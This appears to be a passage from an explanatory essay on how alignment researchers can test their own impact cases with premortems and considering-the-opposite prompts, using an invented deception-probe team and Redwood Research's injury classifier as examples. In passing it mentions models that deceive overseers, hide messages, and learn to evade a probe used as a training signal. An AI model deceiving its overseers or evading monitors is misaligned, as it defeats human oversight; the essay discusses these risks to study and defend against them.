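# Testing the case for one's own alignment research: premortems, red teams and considering the opposite

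## What an impact case is and why its author may misjudge it

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, including future systems that may be far more capable than the people who oversee them. It makes up much of AI safety, which Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* defines as technical work to prevent future systems "from having large unintended negative effects on the world".

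A research agenda is a connected programme of work that a person or team pursues over years. Arb Research sorted the field's papers and posts from the year ending November 2025 into about seventy agendas. Some belong to one tightly organised group, while others have no leader and involve people who may not think of themselves as sharing a programme.

An alignment agenda's impact case is the chain of claims that leads from the work to a lower risk from AI. Many researchers call it a theory of change. Such a case is hard to check because most of the harm that these agendas aim to prevent has not happened yet. A doctor who tests a drug can count recoveries, but an alignment researcher publishes a method now and hopes that it will matter for a system nobody has built. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, a list of open problems from its Alignment Science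 team, notes at the start that such research matters in worlds that AI will already have transformed, and that researchers struggle to tell which of today's work developers will still find useful by then.

The researcher who built the chain usually knows it better than anyone. She also has more reason than most people to want it to hold, because her next grant and the value of her last five years of work depend on it.

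### Direct and indirect routes

A research agenda can lower risk by more than one route. On a direct route, someone uses the method on a dangerous system, as in chain-of-thought monitoring. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a supervisor who reads that text may catch a harmful plan before the model carries it out. Monitoring works only as long as the text reflects the model's real reasoning.

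Work on an indirect route changes what other people know or do, by training researchers, informing policy or building general understanding. Arb Research's review contains many such cases. People who test models' capabilities hope that developers and regulators will then know which security measures they already need. One group makes open tools for explaining AI systems, partly to "level up the whole field". Others collect examples of odd behaviour in language models as raw material for a future theory.

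An indirect route is as legitimate as a direct one, and capability testing could hardly help in any other way. But it works only if somebody reads the result, faces a decision it bears on, and decides differently because of it.

A route to impact is suspect when the team proposes it only after seeing the results. Suppose a team spends three years on a method and then learns that it fails on larger models. The team leader points out that the project trained four doctoral students and taught everyone a good deal about how models work. Both claims are true, but they would also have been true of almost any other agenda the team might have chosen, including one that failed sooner. A defence that holds whatever the results gives no reason to prefer this agenda to another. A team can check itself by asking whether the route was among its original reasons for choosing the work, and whether it is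 a reason to prefer this work to the next best use of the same people. If training had been the purpose, the team would have picked problems for their teaching value and kept track of where its students went.

Some researchers think it is a mistake to demand a route. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which tries to explain models' behaviour from their internal workings, set out a more practical strategy in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. A commenter replied that it is nearly impossible to identify a theory of change in advance for the most important breakthroughs, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying. The commenter offered this as a provocative version of the claim, and it has some force, because a missing route does not prove that work is worthless. But it is much less help in choosing between agendas, since Newton could have defended his years of alchemy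 in the same words. In a companion post, the team takes the middle position that an exploratory project can do without a single confident theory of change but needs at least one somewhat plausible story of how it helps, which the researchers should keep in mind as they work.

### How a researcher's judgement can slip

Motivated reasoning means judging evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants. Suppose a researcher's detector scores well on a benchmark, and she writes up the result the same afternoon. The next month it scores badly, and she spends two weeks looking for a bug in the benchmark. Looking for bugs is good practice, but she does it only when the result is unwelcome, so errors that inflate her method's score go uncorrected.

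Escalation of commitment means continuing or increasing investment in a failing course of action because of what one has already spent on it. For example, a group labels data for eighteen months, and then a new kind of model makes the dataset obsolete. The group votes to continue for six more months because it feels that stopping would waste the labelling. But it can't recover the eighteen months whatever it does, and can only decide how to use the next six.

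Overconfidence is being surer than one's record warrants. The standard way to detect it is to check calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. A doctoral student might say of each of ten experiments that he is 90% sure to finish it by a given date, then finish six on time. A well-calibrated student would finish about nine, so he learns that he was overconfident. But the claim that a research agenda will lower the risk from AI may be tested only once, many years later, or never in a form that anyone can score. A researcher can therefore have an excellent record of predictions about her own experiments and no record of predicting whether an agenda will lower the risk, which determines whether the experiments were worth running.

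Because of these tendencies, a researcher's confidence in her agenda is weak evidence for it on its own. The tendencies don't show that she is wrong, and how strongly they affect scientists judging their own work is a separate empirical question.

Several techniques are meant to supply better evidence. In a premortem, people assume that a plan has already failed and write down why. This uses prospective hindsight, which means explaining a future event as if it had already happened. In response to a consider-the-opposite prompt, a person considers how her belief could be wrong, or how she would have judged the same evidence if it had pointed the other way.

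Other techniques involve other people. A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against a position, whatever their own view, while an authentic dissenter actually rejects it. A red team is a person or group assigned to find ways a plan or claim could fail. A team can also invite outside critics who have no stake in its agenda. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree run a joint project and agree in advance on what evidence would count for each side. They often begin by looking for a crux, a question whose answer would change someone's view of the larger dispute. The team can turn serious objections from any of these techniques into a stopping rule, which specifies in advance a result that will make it end or change the agenda.

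Each of these techniques needs a definite claim to test. If a team says only that its research "contributes to making AI safer", a red team has nothing to attack.

### Writing a case that critics can attack

Arb Research's review is a useful model for writing an impact case. Each entry describes an agenda in a sentence or two and gives its theory of change in a short paragraph. Most entries also classify the agenda by general approach and target case. The general approach is engineering (adjusting a system's outputs), behavioural (studying how inputs lead to outputs), cognitive (studying the algorithms inside), or mathematics and philosophy. The target case is how hard the researchers assume alignment will be. In the mildest case, dangerous capabilities arrive late and the reasoning that models write down is honest. In the worst case, models seek power, hide messages in their outputs and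 deceive their overseers with no earlier warning. A "pessimistic" case lies between these two. Many entries also list which standard alignment problems the agenda would help to solve, who works on it, who funds it, and what critics have said.

A critic can use the target case to judge which objections apply. If a method is meant for the pessimistic case, the good behavior of current models is not an objection to it, and the fact that a model of worst-case cunning would defeat it is only a partial objection.

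The entry on *Lie and deception detectors* shows what this format includes and leaves out. Arb Research estimates that the equivalent of 10 to 50 people work on the topic full-time, and lists the target case as pessimistic. The theory of change is that detectors could flag suspicious behaviour in tests or in deployment, help train models to be more honest, or help audit models before release. Under critiques, the entry notes that researchers have trouble telling strategic deception from low-level "reflexive" behaviour, and that a model playing a liar may not intend to deceive.

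That is a reasonable summary for a survey that spent about two hours on each entry. As an impact case, though, it combines several routes to impact that require different things of a detector. A developer who trains a model against a detector rewards the model for escaping detection as well as for being honest, while a developer who only audits finished models applies no such pressure. The same detector could easily succeed in auditing and fail in training, so a critic who shows that it fails in training has not refuted the case for using it in audits.

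So a team that wants useful criticism should go further than the survey format in four ways. It should state each step as a claim that could turn out false. It should judge each step assuming the earlier ones succeeded, because whether developers would act on a tool's warnings matters only if the tool works. It should say what would have happened without the team. And it should write separate routes as separate chains, so that hopes for one route don't obscure a failure in another.

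### The probe team

The probe team is an invented group that builds tools to detect deception from a model's internal activations, the numbers a neural network computes between its input and its output. A probe is a small classifier that uses those numbers to estimate whether some property, here deception, is present.

The team writes down one direct route, in which a developer runs the tool on a future model that is deceiving its overseers, sees the warning and acts on it. The team divides this route into four steps and gives each a probability. The numbers are invented for illustration.

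| Step | Claim, supposing that the steps above it hold | Invented probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The tool finds the right signal in current models | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| 2 | It still works on far more capable models | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| 3 | It beats cheaper methods that do not look inside the model | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| 4 | A developer acts on its warning | 0.5 | 0.06 |

The rule behind the last column is the chain rule of probability. Writing S₁ to S₄ for the steps and reading the vertical bar as "given",

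P(S₁ and S₂ and S₃ and S₄) = P(S₁) × P(S₂ | S₁) × P(S₃ | S₁, S₂) × P(S₄ | S₁, S₂, S₃).

With the team's numbers that is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.06, or six chances in a hundred.

The team is fictional, but each step corresponds to an unsolved problem in the real field. To train or test a probe for the right signal, the team needs examples labelled by whether the model was deceiving. A false statement is not enough to show this, since the model may be mistaken. In February 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI held a workshop on deception, where about 25 researchers voted on principles for judging detectors. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026) reports near-unanimous agreement that serious work must explain how it establishes whether a model is lying. The participants also wanted researchers to specify whether the target is an intent to deceive, a statement the model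 knows to be false, or a contradiction between prompt and response. A probe can track one of these well and miss the others.

There is little evidence on more capable models. Anthropic calls activation monitoring promising but sees a substantial risk that it will fail when the data change, especially when a probe trained on artificial examples is applied to text the model itself generated. Participants at FAR.AI's workshop broadly agreed that testing a method only on small models reveals little about the largest ones, but they disagreed about how small is too small. One group thought a detector paper on a two-billion-parameter model was probably useless, while others would still learn something from a seven-billion-parameter model.

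The comparison with methods that are easier to develop gets the lowest number. A probe takes work to develop, but running it takes very little compute because it reuses computation that the model performs anyway. Its main rival is black-box monitoring, in which a trusted model checks another model's outputs. FAR.AI's *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* describes this as the leading approach today. A probe could still do better, because a weak monitor may miss information concealed in a stronger model's output, and no output monitor can detect information that the model represents internally but never expresses. FAR.AI makes both arguments, but it also works on methods that look inside the model, so it has a stake in the answer. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* advises trying simple methods first and designing new ones only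 once those have failed. It lists probing as a simple method, alongside prompting the model and reading its reasoning, so a team that plans something more elaborate has to beat ordinary probes as well.

The last step happens outside the laboratory, where a developer who holds back a profitable model because of a warning will have to justify the decision to other people. Google DeepMind's interpretability team notes that serious action requires rigorous evidence. Such evidence is easy to gather when a model misbehaves constantly but hard to gather when it schemes while evading detection, the situation the probe team has in mind. FAR.AI's participants also asked, but did not settle, who is responsible for detecting deception once an outside company is running the model.

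Even a product of 0.06 could justify the team's work, because a 6% chance of catching a dangerous system might be worth far more than the salaries. The useful comparison is with what the same people could do elsewhere.

That comparison is why the case also needs a line on what would happen without the team, since other groups are working on detectors too. Suppose, again with an invented number, that in half of the futures where all four steps succeed, another group would have delivered an equally good tool in time. Then the team's own contribution on this route is 0.03, and the 0.06 is the technology's chance of success. This adjustment is easy to get wrong because the team's success and its competitors' have common causes. If deception leaves a clear trace inside models, both the probe team and its competitors will probably find it.

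### The objection to multiplying steps

Many people distrust this kind of arithmetic. They say that multiplying enough fractions makes any outcome look improbable, so the method would lead us to reject every agenda described in detail. The objection has three parts.

The number of steps in an impact case can distort the estimate of its success. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) multiplies the probabilities of a series of premises that end in catastrophe. Carlsmith grants that people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so extra premises push the result down. Someone who never gives a step more than 0.9 can't give a ten-step plan more than about 0.35, however sound it is. But he also notes that with very few premises, or a direct guess at the conclusion, the estimate can come out too high because it is easy to overlook how many conditions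 have to hold.

The second part concerns steps that succeed or fail together. The chain rule is exact only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, and people find it hard to imagine those successes. Suppose there is an even chance that models represent deception in one common, stable way. If they do, the tool finds the signal with probability 0.9 and keeps working on far more capable models with probability 0.8. If they do not, those probabilities are 0.3 and 0.2. Averaged over both possibilities, the steps have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, which a careless team would multiply to get 0.30. The correct probability that both steps succeed is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.39. Success on current models is evidence that the common representation exists, so the second step has probability 0.65 given the first. With the other two steps unchanged, the product of all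 four rises from 0.06 to 0.078. The gap grows if the comparison with rival methods and the developer's response also depend on that common representation.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps also leaves out other routes to impact. The product is the chance that this particular chain holds, but the agenda could still help in some other way. Similarly, Carlsmith calls his own estimate a lower bound because a catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises are false.

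All three complaints are correct, and a team can address each one. Before estimating a step's probability, it can describe the world in which the earlier steps have succeeded and ask what else would probably be true there. It can redraw the chain with fewer steps and again with more, to see whether the answer changes. And it can guess the overall probability directly, before multiplying. If the probe team guesses 0.3 but the product is 0.06, it should find out why. It may have treated linked steps as independent, had in mind a route it never wrote down, or guessed what it hoped was true.

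Adding routes calls for more suspicion, because it errs in the other direction. If the probe team adds three routes, each with an invented chance of 0.1, and all four routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.94 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), or about 0.31. The team's estimated chance of success has risen fivefold without any new experiment. Independence is also a generous assumption. If every route needs the tool to find the right signal in current models, the total cannot exceed the chance of that step, 0.6, however many routes the team adds. The outcomes may also differ in value. A better dataset for other researchers is worth less than catching a dangerous model before release, and a single figure for "success" hides the difference.

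Each extra route therefore needs its own steps, outcome and account of what would happen without the team, along with the date the team first wrote it down. A route that the probe team wrote down before its first experiment is part of the plan, but if a route first appears in the week after a bad result, the team should have to justify the number it assigns to that route from scratch.

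## Running a premortem

The psychologist Gary Klein designed the premortem for teams whose members keep quiet about their doubts about a plan. He demonstrated the problem in a class he taught at a conference in 2022. McDermott (2023), who took the class, recalls that Klein let everyone study the workshop's agenda and then asked for questions or comments. Nobody spoke, although McDermott had noticed that the order of events looked odd.

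The probe team would probably do no better. If its leader presents the impact case and asks whether anyone has concerns, a doctoral student who doubts that developers will use the tool has to say so in front of the person who writes her references. In a premortem, the leader says that the agenda has already failed and asks why. Everyone has to give a reason, and the student's doubt is a good answer. McDermott, who first encountered the exercise about twenty years earlier, remembers feeling pressure to say something insightful to belong in the room.

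### Klein's procedure

Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, describes a meeting that runs as follows.

1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. In an earlier version, Klein (2003), in *The Pre-Mortem*, has the leader look into a crystal ball and see an embarrassing disaster, but not its cause.
3. Each person spends a few minutes alone writing down every reason for the failure they can think of, especially reasons they would normally keep to themselves because it seems politically unwise to raise them.
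4. Each person in turn reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, and the round continues until the team has recorded them all.
5. After the meeting, the project manager goes through the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

*Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* draws on almost eight years of premortems at a nuclear site. It comes from the Energy Facility Contractors Group (EFCOG), an association of companies that run sites for the US Department of Energy. EFCOG recommends that people write in complete silence for up to twenty minutes, because in ordinary brainstorming the most vocal people set the direction and the others follow. The facilitator ends the writing when fewer than a fifth of the people are still going. People then take turns giving one reason each, so that the first speaker doesn't use up everyone else's list. EFCOG also suggests inviting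 a "wild card", an experienced person from outside the project, and letting each member put sticky notes on the three causes that worry them most. A session takes about three hours, including working out a response to each cause.

Klein describes a premortem by a team that planned to give new algorithms to military air-campaign planners. A member who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers had already built a fast shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. In a session at another organisation, a senior executive suggested that the imagined failure of a research project happened because the team had too little time to prepare a business case before a corporate review. Nobody had mentioned time limits in the 90-minute kickoff meeting, and the project manager quickly changed the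 plan.

The method's inventor picked these stories, so they aren't evidence of how often it works. But in both, somebody in the room already knew about the weakness, and the meeting gave that person a chance to mention it. A researcher who runs a premortem alone may think of more causes than usual, but she won't hear what other people know.

People's candour also depends on who will read the list. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who write about premortems in government, warn that news of the exercise can reach the press or Congress and reduce support for a strategy, and that some participants may use the exercise to weaken the plan. They run premortems quietly, in a trusted group, and keep no written record. A research team with one or two funders has a similar reason to be discreet. But without a record, the team can't check later which causes of failure it foresaw, so keeping a private list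 seems better.

### Three failures to imagine

Unlike most business projects, an impact case has no end date when everyone can see whether it failed, so the team has to choose one. People will write about late hires and broken code if the leader sets the failure six months from now, and about wars and elections if the leader sets it in 2060. A useful date is the earliest at which the team expects to know whether the step in question has succeeded. The probe team chooses October 2028, when its grant ends, to assess whether its tool works, and October 2031 to assess whether the tool has lowered the risk. These choices rest on judgement, since none of the experiments on premortems compared different dates.

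The team runs a separate exercise for each of the two dates. In the first, the leader announces that it is October 2028 and the research has failed. The team members write about the first two steps of their impact case, which are that the tool finds the right signal in current models and that it still works on far more capable ones. One writes that the training examples contained many false statements but few real attempts to deceive, so the probe learned to detect falsehood rather than deception. Another writes that the probe worked on single answers but failed when a model spent hours on a task.

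In the second exercise, the team imagines that it is October 2031 and the tool does everything they hoped, but the risk from AI is no lower. The reasons for this failure will differ from those in the first exercise. A simple monitor that reads a model's outputs may have caught the same cases, or a developer may have seen the warning, retrained the model until the warning went away, and released it. Another group may have published an equally good tool six months earlier, or the one company with a deceptive model may never have installed any detector.

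The team needs a separate session for this because machine-learning researchers can fill a sheet with reasons a method might not work without ever considering the developer. The session also helps them estimate the probabilities of the later steps in the chain, because they have to spend ten minutes writing about a world in which the earlier steps succeeded.

In a third exercise, researchers assume that their work increased the risk. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum proposed this kind of premortem for alignment and AI governance. It focuses on ways the work itself could do damage, rather than on the familiar complaint that a mediocre project takes money from a better one.

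Safety research could make new products possible. The post quotes Ben Garfinkel's example of a house-cleaning robot, which nobody would want to deploy until its makers had solved what is essentially an alignment problem. Garfinkel finds this reassuring, because it gives companies a strong commercial reason to solve the problem first. The post's author worries that a solution good enough for weak systems would then bring in profit that pays for stronger ones. Another worry is that methods that rely on modelling people could make a system better at deceiving its operators. The author wrote all this in one two-hour session and warned that it was probably confused somewhere, so it is best used as a source of prompts for a premortem.

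The probe team can easily fill this sheet too. In one entry, a developer used the probe as a training signal, and the model learned to deceive in a way the probe couldn't detect. In another, a company released a model it would otherwise have held back because the probe found no deception. In a third, the team's public collection of deceptive transcripts ended up in the training data of the next generation of models. Even if these outcomes are unlikely, the team should write them down, because its impact case has no line for harm and so can't produce an estimate below zero.

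### What the experiments measured

Experiments on premortems have measured how confident people were in a plan, how many problems they found in it, and how well they decided or performed afterwards. A technique can easily affect one of these without affecting the others, but people who recommend premortems tend to say only that they work.

Klein gave the best-known figure in 2007, when he wrote that Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington had found in 1989 that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Collins, in *The premortem*, points out that the result was narrower. People who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons, so the study does not support the word "correctly".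 EFCOG relied on Klein's article when it told its members that the technique had increased the ability to identify risks by up to 30%.

The probe team could get the 30% increase by listing thirteen causes instead of ten, and still learn nothing if the extra three are bad luck, politics and the economy.

The 1989 paper does support one detail of the procedure. Whether people treated the outcome as certain made more difference than whether they placed it in the past or the future. So the leader should state as fact that the agenda has failed. Asking people to imagine it is 2031 and consider what might have gone wrong removes the certainty that seems to matter.

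Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016), in *How to catch a black swan*, came closest to testing whether the reasons were right. According to Collins, they randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. Every team then had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had used only a contact fuse, and to recommend changes. A panel of senior faculty, who did not know which technique a team had used, scored the risks for creativity and plausibility and the changes for creativity and usefulness. An item had to score above 70 on both scales to count as good.

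The premortem teams found more good risks and proposed better changes. They were also better at finding dangers that the planners had missed in the historical case behind the scenario. This is evidence that premortems help teams identify risks correctly, but it comes from one scenario and only about twenty teams. Gallop's dissertation on the same comparison, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, reports that the premortem was superior in "three of the hypothesis tests", which suggests that it was not superior in all of them.

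The advantage also depends on what people would have done instead. In a 2017 master's thesis from Michigan Technological University, 72 people evaluated their own group's plan for an engineering task, either with a premortem or by imagining a worst-case scenario. The number of reasons and solutions did not differ significantly between the two methods, although the kinds of reasons did. In another experiment, 82 people evaluated a complex and unfamiliar plan, and the premortem produced more reasons. A team that already considers worst cases may therefore gain less than the comparison with brainstorming suggests.

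EFCOG also reviewed 39 real premortems, which had produced 1,232 risks, an average of 32 each. In the projects that went on to complete a formal risk register, 313 of the 425 entries (74%) came from the premortem and the rest from later reviews. However, EFCOG had no comparison group, and the premortem came first, so it could pick up the obvious risks before the later reviews did. The entries are also only things people worried about, which may never have happened.

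The evidence on confidence is more consistent. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010), 178 university students assessed a lockdown plan for H1N1 influenza under five conditions. According to Collins, students who imagined that the plan had already failed lost about twice as much confidence as those who listed pros and cons, or cons alone. When the students then wrote solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group.

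In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott gave 53 students a plan that allowed them five days to change their passwords after a possible security breach. The premortem group imagined that the plan had completely failed, a second group imagined that it had completely succeeded, and a control group did an unrelated task. Confidence fell most in the premortem group (d = 0.81, where d is the gap between groups in standard deviations). This is a large effect, but the groups averaged fewer than twenty people, so the true effect could be much smaller.

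In a second study of 43 students, Keysor and colleagues found no significant difference in confidence between people who did a premortem alone and people who did one in a group. The reported test statistic and p-value don't match, though neither indicates an effect. A study this small would miss all but a large difference, so it is only slightly encouraging for a researcher working alone.

We can't tell from these experiments whether the lower confidence was more accurate. Nobody carried out the influenza plan, so nobody knows how confident the students should have been, and a technique that made people doubt good plans as much as bad ones would have produced the same results. If the probe team's estimate falls from 0.06 to 0.03 after a premortem, the fall itself isn't evidence that 0.06 was too high. Any evidence would be in the causes the team wrote down. The rise in confidence after the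 students wrote solutions is also a warning, because a team can write a fix beside each cause and feel reassured without having tried any of the fixes.

The most direct evidence that premortems improve performance comes from army cadets. In *Premortem light* (2016), 48 cadets worked in small teams on six unfamiliar field challenges, using a short premortem for half of them and their usual method for the rest. With the premortem, they made better plans and fewer errors, got stuck on one approach less often, and took no more time overall. The 2017 thesis gives the number of cadets as 52 and reports much the same findings. So a premortem can improve performance, at least on tasks where people carry out the plan straight away and soon see whether it works.

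### Blaming causes outside one's control

The largest set of experiments is less encouraging. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2022) reports a pilot and three preregistered studies (planned on record before data collection), with 2,345 people in all. In the first study, 937 people predicted results in the National Basketball Association playoffs. In the other two, 708 people made fantasy football predictions and 615 set themselves a health goal. The 85 people in the pilot solved anagrams. Participants' pay depended on the outcome in every study except the one on health.

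Each participant made a prediction or set a goal and then, in most conditions, listed at least two reasons for an imagined outcome. Some imagined doing badly, as in a premortem, some imagined doing well, which the researchers call a "preparade", and others weren't told whether the outcome was good or bad. Some studies also had a control group that did not do this step. Participants could then try to improve their results, for instance by doing research or updating a prediction, and they also reported how confident they were.

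The premortem lowered confidence, most clearly when compared with imagining success. But people who imagined failure were more likely to give reasons outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and less likely to mention their own skill or effort. Gandhi and colleagues call this self-serving attribution. They found no difference between the groups in how much people did to improve their results.

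Outside causes such as luck decide many basketball games, so someone who predicts them badly may have made no mistake. But luck affects correct predictions just as much, and people who imagined success cited outside causes less often than people who imagined failure. So at least one group explained its results in a way that was biased in its own favor.

The result on action is more worrying for a research team. The participants became less confident but then behaved much as they would have anyway. Blaming the weather would explain this, since it leaves a person with nothing to do differently, but the results don't establish that it was the cause. Klein's procedure ends with a project manager who holds the list and has the job of revising the plan, which could help, and these participants had nobody in that role.

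Even so, the people in the studies by Gandhi and colleagues resemble an alignment researcher in that they were explaining their own imagined failures, as the probe team has to do. The torpedo teams and the influenza students were criticising somebody else's plan and had nothing to lose if it had a fatal flaw.

Suppose the team runs a premortem in which it is 2031 and the tool works, but the risk has not fallen. The team invents possible reasons for this and lists them on the left.

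| First list | The same cause, rewritten as something the team did |
|---|---|
| Timelines were too short | We spent fourteen months on small models and had nothing to offer when developers chose their monitoring systems |
| Labs ignored us | We never asked a developer how many false alarms it could tolerate, and our tool raised too many |
| A cheaper method won | We put off comparing our tool with an output monitor because we expected to lose |
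| Nobody gave us access to the best models | We planned around access that nobody had promised us |

The entries on the left could all be true, but the team could accept them without changing its work. The entries on the right are more embarrassing, and each suggests something to do this month. The team can also turn them into tests, for example by setting a date for the comparison with an output monitor.

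The right-hand column follows the rule that each cause must name something the team did or failed to do. This remedy is an untested guess based on what went wrong for the participants in Gandhi and colleagues' study. Nobody has shown that people who follow it change their plans more often, or for the better.

Applying the rule mechanically would also do harm. If developers would ignore any detector, however good, then calling this a failure of outreach hides the most important fact about the agenda. A facilitator can instead accept the outside cause and ask what the team could have done once it saw it coming. Sometimes the answer will be that the team should have chosen other work, since it controlled that choice from the beginning. An entry might then read: "We built a tool that works only if a company acts against its commercial interest, and we never looked for a company that would."

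Adam Smith, Esq.'s *The Premortem* (2017) quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's guess that a premortem on a plan that is about to go ahead generally won't cause people to abandon it, but will lead to small changes that everyone recognises as improvements. In Klein's last step, the project manager likewise reads the list in order to strengthen the plan. That may be enough for a company launching a product, but the probe team also needs to ask whether it would have started this agenda if it had known that the causes on its list were likely.

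### Redwood Research's injury classifier

Alignment researchers have published at least one frank account of a project that fell short, which makes a good comparison with the probe team's list. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wanted to know whether adversarial training could make a system extremely reliable. In adversarial training, people look for inputs that make a system fail, and the developers train the system on them. The test case was a language model that continued stories, with a classifier to filter out continuations in which somebody got hurt. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, the project's paper, presents this as practice for settings where a single failure could be catastrophic.

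In September 2022, team member dmz looked back on the work in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022). The team had hoped for a system that never, as far as it could tell, produced an injurious continuation, but the result fell well short. Failures turned up even in random samples, and adversarial training had not made them rarer. After about 40 minutes of trying, a colleague found a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies, which the classifier scored as only 0.10% likely to describe an injury. dmz also expresses regret that the tone of the team's first announcement was too positive.

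Nearly all the explanations in the post concern the team's own decisions. Most of the contractors' examples were borderline cases, so the classifier was trained on few gruesome ones. dmz says this was not the contractors' fault, because the team had told them to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping the text injurious. The team updated the model only once while collecting examples with its final tools, so contractors could keep using the same simple tricks. It used small models that learned little from about 6,000 adversarial examples. It also chose a task that the classifier could fail just by misunderstanding a passage, and such failures reveal little about a capable system that does harm on purpose.

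None of the causes in this account is bad luck or other people's indifference, and most come with an alternative that the team could have chosen. A premortem should aim for the same level of detail. It may not match it, though, because dmz was writing with the results in hand, and teams that publish such accounts are probably more candid than most. Somebody might well have written "we updated the model only once" before the project began, but the team probably needed the experiment to discover that small models couldn't fit the adversarial examples.

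Attributing a failure to causes within the team's control can also shield its research agenda from doubt. dmz concludes that the results provide little evidence about whether adversarial training would succeed in an easier setting with better execution, and says the team remained excited about the approach. A commenter asked why the project was ending when the team had so many ideas for fixing it. The reply was that the team expected to learn faster in simpler settings, and that the changes would have meant starting almost from scratch.

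That may have been the right call, but a team that lists only mistakes of execution can always decide that the idea is sound and the next attempt will go better. So the probe team should make itself list at least one cause of failure that is a flaw in the idea itself, and say how it could have found the flaw sooner. For example, it might write, "Models have no single way of representing deception, and we would have seen this in the first year if we had tried one probe on several kinds of lie."

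## Considering the opposite

A premortem tests a whole plan, usually with several people taking part. A researcher can also test a single belief, or her reading of a single result, by asking herself a short question before she settles on an answer. Three such questions have some experimental support. They address different mistakes, so asking only one may leave other mistakes uncorrected.

| Prompt | Mistake it targets | The probe team's version |
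|---|---|---|
| List reasons why the belief may be false | Overlooking contrary evidence that one already has | Why might our tool fail on far more capable models? |
| Imagine the same study with the opposite result | Judging welcome evidence more gently than unwelcome evidence | Would we trust this benchmark if our tool had scored badly on it? |
| List what one does not know | Forgetting how much evidence is missing | What would we have to learn about developers before we could say that they would act on a warning? |

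### Reasons against one's own answer

People who answer quiz questions tend to be too sure of their answers. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) reviews earlier research in which only about 75% of the answers people gave with 90% confidence were right. When people claimed to be certain, they were wrong about 20% of the time.

Koriat and colleagues suspected that people look mainly for evidence that supports the answer they have already picked. In their first experiment, 73 volunteers answered ten two-choice questions as usual, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. For another ten questions, they first wrote down every reason they could find for and against each answer. Their confidence then matched their accuracy much better, and most of the remaining overconfidence was in answers they rated at 90% or higher.

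In a second experiment, 200 volunteers chose an answer and then wrote one reason that supported it, one that contradicted it, or one of each. Writing a contradicting reason improved calibration. Writing one of each improved it slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount. Writing a supporting reason had no effect, presumably because people think of those anyway.

The researchers were surprised that writing both supporting and contrary reasons helped so little, and the result counts against using lists of pros and cons. When people wrote both, the contrary reason was seldom independent of the supporting one and sometimes only qualified it. For example, a member of the probe team might write that the tool works on three models, and then that three is a small number. If she had to write only a contrary reason, she might remember that nearly all the training examples came from models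 playing a role. It therefore seems better to ask for contrary reasons alone.

People find it hard to give reasons against their own answers, even on a topic like the Sabines. Eleven of the 66 people asked for such reasons wrote only or mostly supporting ones. The researchers excluded these 11 from the main analysis, but the improvement was still significant when they were included.

In the first experiment, people's confidence in an answer rose with the combined strength of the reasons for it (a correlation of 0.56) but had almost no relation to the strength of the reasons for the rejected answer (0.03). Listing contrary reasons seems to have made people less sure in general, but no less sure when those reasons were strong than when they were weak. The probe team could make the same mistake by lowering each of its four probabilities a little. It would do better to find the step with the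 most serious reason against it and lower that probability the most.

Those probabilities are also prone to anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have just considered. If the team leader says the second step is "about fifty-fifty", the others will probably give answers near 0.5. After earlier studies had found that neither prizes for accuracy nor explicit warnings removed the effect, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, tried asking people for reasons the number might be wrong.

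An experimenter showed a ten-year-old Opel to 44 mechanics and 16 car dealers and asked them what it was worth. He mentioned his own guess of either 2,800 or 5,000 German marks. He told half of the experts that a friend thought 2,800 was too low, or 5,000 too high, and asked them what argued against the figure. Among the experts who weren't asked this, those who heard the high figure valued the car at 3,563 marks on average and those who heard the low figure at 2,520, a gap of 1,043 marks. Among those who were asked, the averages were 3,130 and 2,783, a gap of 347.

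One question thus removed about two-thirds of the effect, among experienced people who had the car in front of them. Each group had only fifteen people, so the true reduction could be much smaller or larger. The experts also had no stake in the experimenter's guess.

In a second study, 31 students considered a figure of 20% or 80%, then estimated the chances of two events in German politics. Some listed reasons why the event would happen, and others listed reasons why it would not. Reasons for the event raised the estimates and reasons against it lowered them, whichever figure the students had seen, so the technique would make an accurate estimate worse as readily as it corrects a bad one. Mussweiler and colleagues accept this and warn that people may correct for an influence that was never there.

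So if the leader's 0.5 was about right, asking the team why it is too high will produce a number that's too low. When nobody knows which way a figure is off, half the team could write down why it is too high and the other half why it is too low, before anyone gives an estimate. Nobody in these experiments tried that arrangement, but it spares each person from writing both kinds of reason.

### The same study with the opposite result

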